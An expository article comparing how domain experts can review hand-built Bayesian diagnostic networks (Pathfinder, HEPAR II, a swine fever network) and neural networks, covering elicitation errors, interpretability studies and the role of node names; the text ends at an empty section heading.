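# Expert review of hand-built Bayesian networks and of neural networks, with evidence from medical diagnosis

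## What an expert can inspect in a Bayesian network and in a neural network

A Bayesian network is a graph of named variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Older sources call it a belief network. In a network for medical diagnosis, the variables stand for diseases, symptoms and test results. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and a program calculates how probable each disease is given those findings.

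Some Bayesian networks are hand-built, meaning that people supplied the arrows, the probabilities or both. The builder usually gets these by elicitation, which involves asking specialists what influences what, and how strongly. In other Bayesian networks, a program estimates the probabilities, and sometimes the arrows, from patient records. A neural network also gets its numbers from data, but most of them belong to nodes without names.

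This contrast has given Bayesian networks a reputation for transparency. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes the interpretability of their predictions as their major advantage. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (2026) presents their explicit probability tables as a remedy for the opacity that keeps other models out of clinics. In *Bayesian vs Neural Networks* (2021), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that the builder of a Bayesian model can tell doctors and regulators exactly what the model does and what evidence supports each part.

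If that is right, a domain expert (a specialist in the disease, who need not know the modelling method) should be able to review such a network and find its mistakes. Several decades of diagnostic systems provide evidence on whether experts can actually do this.

### The graph and its tables

Each arrow runs from a parent to a child and records a direct influence. The arrows may not form a loop. Every variable has a probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete description of a patient:

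P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Statisticians call this product the factorisation of the joint distribution. A program can use it to calculate the probability of any variable given any others, whichever way the arrows point.

A missing arrow also represents the claim that one variable does not directly affect another. More exactly, once the values of a variable's parents are known, only its own effects, direct or indirect, can help to predict it from the rest of the graph. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted online in 2016), gives the example of a house owner whose neighbour telephones to report a burglar alarm. Arrows run from burglary to alarm and from alarm to telephone call, but not from burglary to call. If the owner already knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary does not change the probability of the call.

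Claims of independence make it feasible for experts to supply the probabilities a network needs. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, describe CHILD, a network for "blue" babies with congenital heart disease, which grew out of a study with Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It has 20 variables and needed 230 numbers from expert judgement. Without any claims of independence, even 20 variables with only two values each would need 1,048,575. The builder also draws the graph before asking for any numbers because, according to Heckerman, people find it much easier to say that one thing is irrelevant to another than to estimate a probability.

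### Flu, pneumonia and fever

A network with two diseases and one symptom is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose 10% of patients have flu and 2% have pneumonia. Both diseases cause fever, so an arrow runs from each disease to fever. No arrow joins the diseases.

The builder could ask an expert for each row of the fever table, or use noisy-OR, a rule that fills in the table from one number per cause, assuming that the causes act independently. Suppose flu produces a fever with probability 0.8, pneumonia produces one with probability 0.9, and 5% of people have a fever for reasons outside the model (a background rate called the "leak"). A patient then has no fever only if none of the causes present, including those outside the model, produces one. For a patient with both diseases, the probability of this is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019, so the probability of fever is 0.981.

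| Flu | Pneumonia | Probability of this combination | Probability of fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.882 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.098 | 0.81 |
| no | yes | 0.018 | 0.905 |
| yes | yes | 0.002 | 0.981 |

A patient arrives with a fever. Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.1417, the overall probability of fever. The two rows with pneumonia contribute 0.0183 of that, so the fever raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.02 to 0.0183 / 0.1417, or about 0.13.

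Then a test shows that the patient has flu. Only the two flu rows still apply, and pneumonia's share of them is 0.00196 / 0.0813, about 0.024. Flu accounts for the fever, so the fever no longer gives the doctor much reason to suspect pneumonia. This is called explaining away. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), illustrate it with a sneezing person: a cat in the room makes an allergy more likely and therefore a cold less likely. The graph has no arrow for this effect. Flu and pneumonia are independent until the doctor knows about the fever, and after that, learning about one changes the probability of the other.

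A table for fever with two yes/no causes has four rows, and each further cause doubles that number. Ten causes need 1,024 rows, which is more than any specialist will estimate carefully. Noisy-OR needs only eleven numbers, a strength for each cause and the background rate. Renooij and van der Gaag (2019), in *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models*, describe such rules as completing an exponentially large table from a linear number of parameters. In QMR-BN, a network for internal medicine that Henrion and colleagues describe, each finding has on average about 80 diseases that could cause it. A full table for one such finding would have 2⁸⁰ rows. With noisy-OR, the whole network uses about 40,000 strengths, plus a background rate for each of some 4,000 findings.

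Noisy-OR needs fewer judgements because it assumes that the causes act independently. The graph looks the same whether the fever table came from noisy-OR or from 1,024 separate judgements, so an expert who approves the arrows has not necessarily accepted that assumption.

### From rules to probabilities

Before Bayesian networks, medical programs of the 1960s and 1970s had already tried to put specialists' knowledge into a form that other people could read. They used Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, with the simplifying assumptions that each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, given the disease, the findings are independent of one another. Some did very well. Henrion and colleagues cite a system for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. But the programs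 were awkward to use, and critics thought the assumptions so crude that the method became known as "idiot's Bayes".

In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan instead used if-then rules in MYCIN, an expert system for meningitis and blood infections. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that indicated how far the evidence should shift belief in the conclusion. The format was appealing because a doctor could consider one rule at a time, and a builder could add or delete a rule without changing the others.

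Heckerman shows the problem with this, using the burglar alarm again. Two sensible rules are that the alarm is evidence of a burglary and that an earthquake is a reason to expect the alarm. If the radio reports an earthquake, these rules raise belief in the alarm and therefore in a burglary, when belief in a burglary ought to fall. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary does not help, because it would lower the probability of a burglary even when nobody had heard an alarm. The problem arises whenever one effect has several causes, which is nearly always the case in medicine.

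So an expert could have read and agreed with every rule and still missed the error, because it lay in how the rules combined. Henrion and colleagues write of a "myth of modularity", and they add that the restrictive assumptions of the early Bayesian programs were at least explicit, while those of the rule-based systems were harder to see. That seems a strong point in favour of Bayesian networks for expert review, since anyone who knows how to interpret a missing arrow between two variables can see the independence claims.

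By the late 1980s researchers had found algorithms that use the missing arrows to shorten the calculation, which made probability practical again for large problems. Probability also suited the experts better than MYCIN's rules did. Those rules ran from symptom to disease, but according to Heckerman physicians prefer to judge how often a disease produces a symptom, and a Bayesian network can use the judgement in that form. Shortliffe also changed his mind. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (1992), he and Heckerman conclude that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. When the builders of Pathfinder, a system for lymph-node pathology, switched from other schemes to probabilities, their expert noticed the improvement immediately without knowing which version was running.

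### A neural network for the same patients

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes deep learning models as layers of nodes that act somewhat like brain cells. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's output fits a set of examples.

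Here is one small enough to write out. Let F be 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 if not, and let U do the same for flu. Between input and output sit two hidden nodes:

A = max(0, F)
B = max(0, F + U − 1)
score = −6.19 + 5.20 A − 2.70 B

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of pneumonia. The probability is 0.024 for a patient with fever and flu, 0.27 for a patient with fever but no flu, and 0.002 for a patient without fever, with or without flu. The Bayesian network gives the same probabilities.

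Replacing A with max(0, F − U), and the last line with −6.19 + 5.20 A + 2.49 B, leaves the four answers unchanged. But the weight on B, the node that switches on when a patient has both fever and flu, changes from −2.70 to +2.49. A doctor might conclude from the original version that B counts against pneumonia, and from the altered version that it counts in favour. The doctor would learn nothing about pneumonia from either conclusion, because the meaning of a weight depends on what the other nodes compute.

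Anyone can inspect the weights of a neural network and use them to reproduce its output exactly, but the weights do not contain the 2% rate of pneumonia or the 0.9 chance that it causes fever as separate entries that a doctor could check. PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose workings are either unknown to the observer or "known but uninterpretable", and the weights fit the second part of that definition. If the background rate of fever turned out to be 10%, the builder of the Bayesian network would change one number, while in the neural network the weights on A and B would both have to change. Reiter emphasizes this advantage of Bayesian networks, giving the example of new vaccine data that a builder could add to one part of a Covid model without changing the rest.

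The small neural network also handles only one query. If nobody has tested for flu, the Bayesian network still gives 0.13, but the neural network has no value of U for "not known" unless its designer adds one and trains the network to use it.

Real neural networks are far bigger. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026) compares a Bayesian network with several learned models, including a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 nodes. With nine inputs, a network of that size has 2,201 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions.

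### Readable, possible to follow, possible to correct

People tend to use "interpretable" to mean several things at once. It can mean that a model has a readable form, with named parts and numbers that can each be understood on their own. It can mean that a person can follow the model's reasoning, either by seeing why particular findings led to an answer or by predicting its next answer. It can also mean that a person can find the model's errors. The natural assumption that each of these leads to the next needs evidence.

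Even with a Bayesian network, an expert who can read the form may not be able to follow the reasoning. Reiter, who favours these networks, calls them transparent but not intuitive, since most people struggle with complex probabilistic reasoning. Explaining the fall from 0.13 to 0.024 took a four-row table and two divisions, and CHILD has 20 variables.

A large set of experiments tested whether people who can follow a model's reasoning are better at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a simple formula, a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the formula used either two features or eight, and only some people saw the weights. Those who saw the two-feature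 formula with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict, so they could follow it. But for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the formula priced much too high, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the mistake than people who could not.

The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that these apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better if they wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. This suggests that how the review is arranged matters, as well as the model.

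Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, scored understanding and error-finding separately. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect every curve. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how the model behaved and about 33% of those on where it went wrong, compared with 20% and 17% for guessing. Their own predictions were still clearly more accurate than the model's, but the researchers could not tell whether participants had understood the model or just knew something about bicycles.

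None of these participants was a specialist judging a model of a specialist subject, and none of the models was a Bayesian network. A pathologist may well judge a pathology model better than members of the public judge a model about apartments. But a readable model does not guarantee that people will find its errors, and researchers seldom check. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) began with 18,254 papers on explainable AI and reported the result in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in 11%. They argue that explainability depends on who needs the explanation and for what, as well as on the model.

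### What can be wrong, and how to look for it

The small fever network has no arrow from flu to pneumonia, although flu can lead to pneumonia. Many doctors will have noticed this mistake. It is a structural error, meaning that a variable, arrow or independence assumption is missing or wrong. Suppose that 8% of flu patients have pneumonia while the overall rate stays at 2%. With the arrow, the network gives a patient with fever and flu a probability of pneumonia of about 0.095. Without it, the network gives 0.024, a quarter of that. The missing arrow makes the answer wrong even if every number in the network is correct.

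Errors of omission are common in the structure of hand-built networks because builders have to keep the networks small. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* acknowledges that its expert-elicited network for spinal disease lacks certain risk factors known from the literature. The developers asked spinal experts what was missing, but the experts did not agree on any addition.

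A parameter error is a wrong probability or weight in a model whose structure is right. For example, most doctors would notice if someone typed 0.2 instead of 0.02 as the rate of pneumonia. Other parameter errors are harder to recognise because nobody has the correct figure. *Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect* presents a network for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia in which one table links general health to endurance, complications and stage of disease. Its developers say that a medical expert had to "guesstimate" the entries because no data existed.

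Grounding is the match between a variable and the thing in the world that its name refers to. "Fever" could mean a thermometer reading above some threshold or a patient's remark on the telephone, and a probability of 0.9 might be right for one and wrong for the other. The CHILD network treats this carefully, with one variable for an enlarged left ventricle and another for the *report* of one, allowing for 5% false positives and 10% false negatives. There is disagreement over how much a reader can learn from a variable's name about what the variable stands for.

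A model can also be sound for one setting but wrong for another. A 2% rate of pneumonia might be right for a family doctor's patients but far too low for a hospital ward. A model can also be out of date. The leukaemia network left out two newer classes of drug that were already recommended for first-line treatment.

Expert review is any procedure in which a domain expert looks for errors in a model. The expert can read the model, test it or judge its outputs. Reading means going through the variables, arrows and tables. In testing, the expert makes up a case, predicts how the model should respond, and runs it. For example, a doctor might enter fever, then add flu, and check that the probability of pneumonia falls by a believable amount. To judge outputs, the expert looks at the model's answers for real patients, without needing to look inside it. Testing and judging outputs work on both neural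 networks and Bayesian networks. The Bayesian network should have its advantage in reading, though reading will do little to reveal errors of grounding or setting, since the variables, arrows and tables look the same wherever the hospital uses the network.

A Bayesian network can predict poorly even after experts have approved its graph, as a study by Uchiyama and colleagues shows. Their network predicts survival after radiosurgery for brain metastases. An algorithm drafted the graph, an expert neurosurgeon adjusted it, and four other physicians confirmed it. The probabilities came from patient records. On 350 further patients, the network's predictions were worse than predicting the average survival for everyone. It failed to identify patients who lived unexpectedly long, as did six physicians working from the same information.

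Uchiyama and colleagues attribute this to factors that nobody had recorded or modelled. That is probably part of the explanation, but the neural network, using the same data set, had a typical error of 11.4 months, compared with 14.9 for the Bayesian network. The two figures come from different test procedures, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that the records held information the approved model did not use. Some of the loss may have occurred when the builders divided survival time into coarse bands, a choice that the graph's arrows do not show. Physicians who share the neurosurgeon's training may have found the graph convincing because it left out the same things they would have left out.

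## How diagnostic networks are built from interviews, and where errors enter

Most hand-built diagnostic networks come from interviews with one specialist, or very few, even when doctors elsewhere will use them. *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues) reports that this is common practice because construction takes so much of an expert's time. A second expert who reviews such a network is therefore checking a colleague's choices, some of which are much easier to see in the finished network than others.

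Pathfinder, an unusually well-documented network, helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. This is difficult work. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study in which specialists changed as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. David Heckerman built the network with one main expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Heckerman frankly describes what went wrong as they built it.

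Two later networks are useful for comparison. One, from the Netherlands, is meant to help vets recognise classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs whose early signs resemble those of ordinary infections. *Developing a Bayesian Network for Clinical Diagnosis in Veterinary Medicine* (Geenen and van der Gaag) reports that in the Dutch epidemic of 1997–98 the virus probably spread for six weeks, to 39 herds, before anyone detected it. The other is HEPAR II, a Polish network for 11 liver diseases, which Oniśko (2007) describes in *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models*. People supplied both the arrows and the probabilities for all three networks, although HEPAR II also has a version with probabilities learned from 699 patient records.

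| Network | Variables | Probabilities | Who supplied the probabilities | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 108 findings, and one disease variable with 63 values | 74,854 | one expert, who assessed 13,736 of them | about 85 hours |
| Swine fever | 42 | over 2,400 | two experts together | 12 interviews in 18 months |
| HEPAR II | 70 | 370 | one expert | about 60 hours |

### Choosing the variables

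The builder must first decide which diseases and findings to include, and which values each can take. Four lymph-node pathologists met to settle this for Pathfinder and found that they used the same words differently. Heckerman and colleagues report that one called Sternberg-Reed cells (large abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease) "rare" if there were one to five in a four-square-centimetre section of the node, while another used "rare" for one to ten. The four debated each definition, and Nathwani settled any remaining disagreements. A later reader who sees only the word "rare" will probably apply a personal threshold without noticing that it differs from the agreed one.

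The builders of the swine fever network avoided a similar mistake. One variable records whether a pig has an infection of the womb, with the values "no", "early" and "late". The value "no" is evidence against swine fever in a sow, but it is not evidence either way in a boar, which can never have the infection. Geenen and van der Gaag therefore added the value "not applicable" and an arrow from the type of pig, which together increased the variable's table from 24 entries to 160. The experts did not have to judge the added entries, because they were all 0 or 1. If the builders had missed this problem, another vet could have found it by reading the network, but only if they thought of boars.

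An earlier version of Pathfinder treated the two forms of necrotizing lymphadenitis as one disease. One form always has dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells. The other may have no dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both forms. But each finding was possible in the merged disease, and the network had no arrow between the findings, so it treated them as independent and kept the disease as a possible diagnosis. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) uses this example to explain how merging diseases can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A pathologist reading the list of diseases would not have noticed the error, because finding it requires considering the merged disease, the two findings and the missing arrow together.

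Any hepatologist could spot some other weaknesses by looking at the values a variable can take. For example, HEPAR II records alcohol abuse only as present or absent, so when Oniśko asked how often it leads to fatty liver, the expert had to average over patients at very different stages of alcoholism.

Omissions are harder to notice. Nathwani had left several useful findings out of the earlier version of Pathfinder because he had not thought of them. He remembered them when Heckerman asked him to take the diseases two at a time and say what would tell each pair apart. A reviewer could ask the same question, which is likely to work better than reading a list of a hundred findings and trying to think of what is missing.

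### Drawing the arrows

Next, the builder asks experts which variables influence which others. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, describe causality as the usual guide. Experts can talk about the disease or its symptoms, whichever comes more naturally, and the builder draws each arrow from cause to effect.

In the earlier version of Pathfinder, the only arrows ran from the disease to the findings, as in the "idiot's Bayes" programs. Nathwani knew that some findings also depended on each other. In certain diseases, for example, a lymph node with abundant follicles (round clusters of immune cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses, the channels that run between the follicles. But when Heckerman asked which findings depended on each other across the whole subject, Nathwani sometimes could not answer. He had never thought about some pairs of findings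 together, because each finding helped him with a different group of diseases and he never confused the groups.

Heckerman's solution was the similarity network, which he illustrates with five causes of a sore throat. The expert first draws a line between any two diseases that doctors are likely to confuse, such as strep throat and viral pharyngitis. For each line, the expert imagines a patient who definitely has one of the two diseases, and draws a small network containing only the findings that help to decide between them. In the network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis, an arrow runs from "tonsils involved" to "pus on the tonsils", because the chance of pus depends on whether one tonsil, both or neither is affected, even when the disease is known. The network that separates an abscess beside the tonsil from an infection of the tonsil itself has no arrows between findings. A program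 then combines the small networks into a full network, which includes every arrow that appears in any of them.

This method let Nathwani do what he had been unable to do directly. He connected the 63 diseases in about 3 hours and drew the small networks in another 32 hours. If he had already joined two findings in one small network, the program joined them in the next, and he only had to confirm or delete the arrow. This saved a lot of work, but it could also have made a mistaken arrow easy to repeat.

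Two findings that never appear in the same small network have no arrow between them in the full one. From the expert's other answers, the program infers that they are independent, though he never said so. Heckerman proved that this inference is valid under certain conditions, one of which is that no probability in the network is exactly zero. Pathfinder has many zero probabilities, so Nathwani had to check the full graph by reading it. He spent more than eight hours going through independence claims and deciding whether he accepted them, which he described as "quite painful". Heckerman concludes that an expert who finds it hard to draw a whole graph should not be expected to validate it afterwards.

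This is direct and discouraging evidence about reading a large graph. Nathwani knew the subject, the method and this particular network better than any outside reviewer would. He accepted the claims he considered, but some must have concerned pairs of findings he had been unable to judge a few months earlier. A second pathologist would do better to review the small networks, most of which contain only a handful of findings about a choice pathologists face in practice.

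Reviewers can also look for patterns that suggest a missing arrow. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) describe two that they used this way in *Update on the Pathfinder Project*. In one, the absence of a finding makes another meaningless. For example, if there are no small lymph cells, their shape can't be described. In the other, different kinds of cell share the limited space in a lymph node, so more of one kind means fewer of the others.

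Builders sometimes leave arrows out deliberately. The percentages of six cell types in a lymph node cannot add up to more than 100, so strictly speaking all six should be connected to one another. Heckerman and Nathwani left those arrows out and added an artificial variable that rules out impossible totals. A careful reader could see that the arrows were missing, but would need the builders' notes to learn that this was a compromise and how they had made up for it.

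The 121 arrows in HEPAR II took about 50 hours of interviews, 40 with the hepatologist Hanna Wasyluk and 10 with a pathologist and a specialist in infectious diseases. The experts spent some of that time in group sessions, re-examining arrows they had already agreed on. Oniśko also recommends consulting doctors who did not help build the network, and reports that important questions about HEPAR II came up at a few such meetings. This suggests that outside experts can find things to question in a network's structure, at least when its builders are there to explain it.

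### Asking for the probabilities

Published research supplies only some of the probabilities a network needs. Coupé and colleagues point out that medical papers often report how common a symptom is among people with a disease but not among people without it. The papers also seldom give figures for intermediate stages of a disease that nobody can observe directly. Patient records tend to have the same gaps, so the expert has to fill them.

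The simplest method is to ask the expert to give a probability as a number or mark it on a line from 0 to 100%. The builder often asks how many of 100 patients with a disease would have a given symptom. In more elaborate methods, the expert chooses between bets, and the builder works out the probability from the choices. Those methods are too slow when a network needs hundreds of probabilities. The Dutch group instead printed each question as a short passage of veterinary prose beside a scale marked with both numbers and words, such as "improbable" at 15 and "expected" at 75. Oniśko cites a rate of 150 to 200 probabilities an hour for this method.

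Coupé and colleagues warn that the plain scale with a question about 100 patients gives experts little to go on and can produce very inaccurate answers. Oniśko's expert found such questions helpful. Both can be true, because an expert can find a question easy to answer and still answer it inaccurately.

An interviewer can at least make clear which patients a question is about. Oniśko's expert first put the probability of functional hyperbilirubinemia, an inherited liver condition, at 0.8 for men under 30 because she was thinking of the patients in her hospital. She changed it to 0.1 once she understood that the question was about the general population. After that, Oniśko would ask her to imagine a tram with 100 people on it. Another hospital specialist reading the table might well have made the same assumption and approved the 0.8.

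Nathwani's most damaging mistake was to give some findings a probability of zero for a disease when they were only unlikely. A network multiplies probabilities, so observing such a finding rules out the disease regardless of all the other evidence. In early trials of Pathfinder, this ruled out the correct disease in more than 10% of cases. Nathwani then reassessed every probability, paying close attention to rare events. He also changed the order of the questions. At first he went through all the findings for one disease at a time, but he much preferred to take one finding and compare it across all the diseases.

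A reviewer could have caught many of these errors, but not all, by listing the zeros and checking whether each one marked a truly impossible finding. Even after the reassessment, Nathwani believed that clusters of a certain immune cell never appeared in most of the diseases, and a colleague who shared that belief would have accepted those zeros. While testing the system, Nathwani saw small numbers of the clusters in unexpected places, and he needed another year of watching for them in his daily work before he could give better figures.

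When Heckerman and Nathwani added arrows between findings, the number of probabilities rose from 16,620 to 74,854. They made this manageable with partitions, in which the expert sorts the diseases into groups that are alike with respect to one finding and gives one set of probabilities for each group. In the sore throat example, spots on the palate are likely in two of the diseases and unlikely in the other three, so the expert gives two sets of probabilities instead of five. In Pathfinder, partitions left Nathwani with 13,736 probabilities to assess, which took 39 hours, including the sorting.

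Partitions also removed an error that is almost invisible in a table. Nathwani could rarely repeat a probability to more than one significant figure. For the earlier version, he had judged separately how often dead tissue appears in each aggressive disease, and his answers differed slightly. In the network, these differences counted as evidence for one disease over another, as if they were medical facts. With a partition, he put the aggressive diseases in one group and gave a single answer for all of them. A disease placed in the wrong group can get the wrong probabilities, but a pathologist can check a group by reading it. More than 40% of the findings have fewer than ten groups.

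Nathwani spent 39 hours supplying numbers for the tables, about ten seconds for each. At that speed, a second expert would need over 200 hours to review all 74,854 numbers in them. HEPAR II's expert spent about ten hours on 370 probabilities, or a minute and a half each. Oniśko read many of them back to her as percentages, asking, for example, whether she meant that 30% of patients with gallstones have raised amylase. The expert often reconsidered and changed the figure.

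Reading the tables can reveal errors in a network of that size. Oniśko prints HEPAR II's table for bleeding, which has only 12 entries. The probability of bleeding rises as the patient's INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, goes from "normal" to "very low". Doctors normally worry about bleeding when the INR is high. Either the labels are misleading or the probabilities are reversed, and a second doctor would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

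HEPAR II also uses noisy-OR, a shortcut that needs only one number per cause, for 25 of its variables. To check whether this was justified for nausea, Oniśko asked the expert to imagine two patients taking drugs that are toxic to the liver, one of whom also abused alcohol. If the drugs posed a significantly different risk to the drinker, the causes did not act independently and noisy-OR was wrong. If an expert knew of no such interaction, Oniśko thought it reasonable to assume that any interaction was weak or absent. The model can therefore treat causes as independent only because the expert didn't know how they interact, and a second expert could challenge that assumption only if asked the same question.

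### Revising

Pathfinder's 85 hours do not include testing and correction. Nathwani tried the final version on about 70 imagined patients, and when he disliked a diagnosis, he and Heckerman could usually find the cause and fix it. Coupé and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which the builder starts with rough probabilities and refines only those that affect the results.

Corrections can introduce new errors. In Pathfinder, the probability of broken-up cell nuclei depends on the disease and on whether there is dead tissue. Nathwani had said that cat scratch disease never occurs without dead tissue, so the builders did not need to ask him about nuclei in that case and filled the row with zeros. If he later decided that it could, the row would need real probabilities, and the builders could easily forget to add them. Heckerman and Nathwani made several mistakes of this type even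 though they were watching for them, and one went unnoticed until the formal evaluation. Finding these mistakes takes no medical knowledge, because the probabilities in any row should add up to 1, and a program can check that far more reliably than a person reading thousands of rows.

### One expert's numbers beside those of 38 others

The two swine fever experts attended every interview together and always reached a consensus. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but colleagues from the same institute may share the same habits, and a table of agreed numbers does not show how much the experts differed at first.

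By December 2006, the Dutch group's network had 32 variables and over 1,100 probabilities, all from one Dutch expert. Between then and May 2007, at meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland, van der Gaag and colleagues asked 38 pig vets and researchers for some of the same probabilities. They chose relations between disease and symptoms that ought to be the same everywhere. Each row of the table below is based on 30 to 32 answers.

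| Sign in the pig | Dutch expert | Average of the others | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, with swine fever only | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.15–0.95 |
| Tear marks, with swine fever and a gut infection | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15–0.85 |
| Tear marks, with swine fever and a respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.10–1.00 |
| Tear marks, with swine fever and both infections | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.20–1.00 |
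| Snivelling, with an infected upper airway | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26–1.00 |
| Snivelling, without an infected upper airway | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05–0.96 |

The experts' answers cover most of the probability scale. Both of the Dutch expert's figures for snivelling are lower than any other expert's. Even within one country, the answers for tear marks in pigs with swine fever alone ranged from 0.40 to 0.95.

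Some of the differences between the experts' answers have little to do with pigs. In one country the average answer to the first question was 0.21, far below the rest. The experts there said that their country had no swine fever, which would make the question hard. But a recording of the meeting suggests that a poor translation had led them to estimate how often tear marks would be *absent*. Subtracting 0.21 from 1 gives 0.79, much closer to the other countries' answers. The Dutch expert had worked on the network for over two years and had learned to treat anything the question did not mention as unknown, while the others may have assumed the details of a typical case. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues add in *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts* that pigs in different countries may really differ because of their housing, feed or health.

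The experts agreed much more about which probabilities should be higher. Of the 29 who gave both probabilities for snivelling, 28 (97%) made it at least as likely with an infected airway as without one. For tear marks, the researchers expected the probability to be lowest with swine fever alone, then to rise with a gut infection, a respiratory infection and finally both. The answers of 18 out of 29 experts (62%) followed that order. Random answers without ties would follow it about one time in 24, so 62% shows real agreement. Still, more than a third of the experts departed from an order that the researchers took to be common knowledge.

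Van der Gaag and colleagues think that people answer the first question from memory, then adjust that answer up or down for related questions. The starting point varies with experience, but the direction of each adjustment comes from knowledge that most vets share. In six of the 11 series that broke the expected order, the expert had adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The researchers therefore suggest that builders agree on the order first, then ask for the numbers in that order, starting from at least one reliable figure from research or data.

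Experts can agree on the order of probabilities but still disagree widely about their sizes. The Dutch expert's figures imply that snivelling is 20 times as likely with an infected airway as without one, while the other experts' averages imply that it is about two and a half times as likely. Both sets of numbers have the right order, but snivelling would be much stronger evidence of an infected airway in a network that used the Dutch expert's figures.

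When a second expert objects to a number, it is therefore not obvious whether the number is wrong. Good data from the right population can settle the matter. Most of the swine fever probabilities had no such data, and averaging the experts' answers would have included answers to a mistranslated question. Heckerman treats a probability as one person's degree of belief, and conjectures that experts assume many things are independent because nobody could keep track of all the connections. On this view, the builder's job is to record the expert's beliefs faithfully and correct them later if data contradict them. A network could therefore record Nathwani's beliefs about lymph nodes accurately even if those beliefs were wrong.

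Reviewers can be more confident about mistakes that do not depend on whose estimate is better. For example, two probabilities may be in an order that no specialist would defend, a zero may rule out something that a colleague has seen, or a figure may describe hospital patients when the network is meant for the general population. A reviewer who would have put 0.74 where the Dutch expert put 0.20 disagrees with the expert, but would need evidence from pigs to show that 0.20 was an error.

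## Whether a node's name shows what the node represents

A Dutch vet can object to the figure of 0.20 for snivelling because it is labelled "snivelling". In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that such names are the reason Bayesian networks look so much easier to read than neural networks, and that nothing in the model checks whether the names are right. Wentworth works on AI alignment and was not writing about medicine, but if he is correct, an expert who reads a diagnostic network relies mostly on its labels to understand it.

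### A diagnostic network without its names

Wentworth's example is a small graph like those in Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The program that calculates with this graph doesn't use the words that make its meaning seem obvious to a reader, and it would give the same answers if the builder replaced every word with a random string. The same code could describe someone whose sleep depends on room temperature and exercise, which both vary with the season, and whose sleep affects their work the next day.

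The small fever network can be treated the same way, with flu renamed G1, pneumonia G2 and fever G3. G1 has a probability of 0.1 and G2 of 0.02, and an arrow runs from each to G3. Learning that G3 is present raises the probability of G2 to about 0.13, and then learning that G1 is also present lowers it to 0.024, just as with the original names.

With random strings as node names, a reader could still check that each row of probabilities adds up to 1 and that the entry for both causes together, 0.981, follows from the other three entries by the noisy-OR rule. But a doctor could no longer object that 2% is too low for a hospital ward, or that the graph has no arrow from flu to pneumonia, even though flu can lead to it.

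Wentworth agrees that a model isn't meant to connect words to the world, but says that interpretability is about exactly this connection. Neural network researchers count it as a success when they find a node that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network would be to delete the names and work out from the rest what each variable stands for. Wentworth thinks nobody is any better at that than at interpreting neural networks. He suggests that the success of deep learning is lucky, because people are not tempted to think they know what an unnamed node means.

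### An older warning about names

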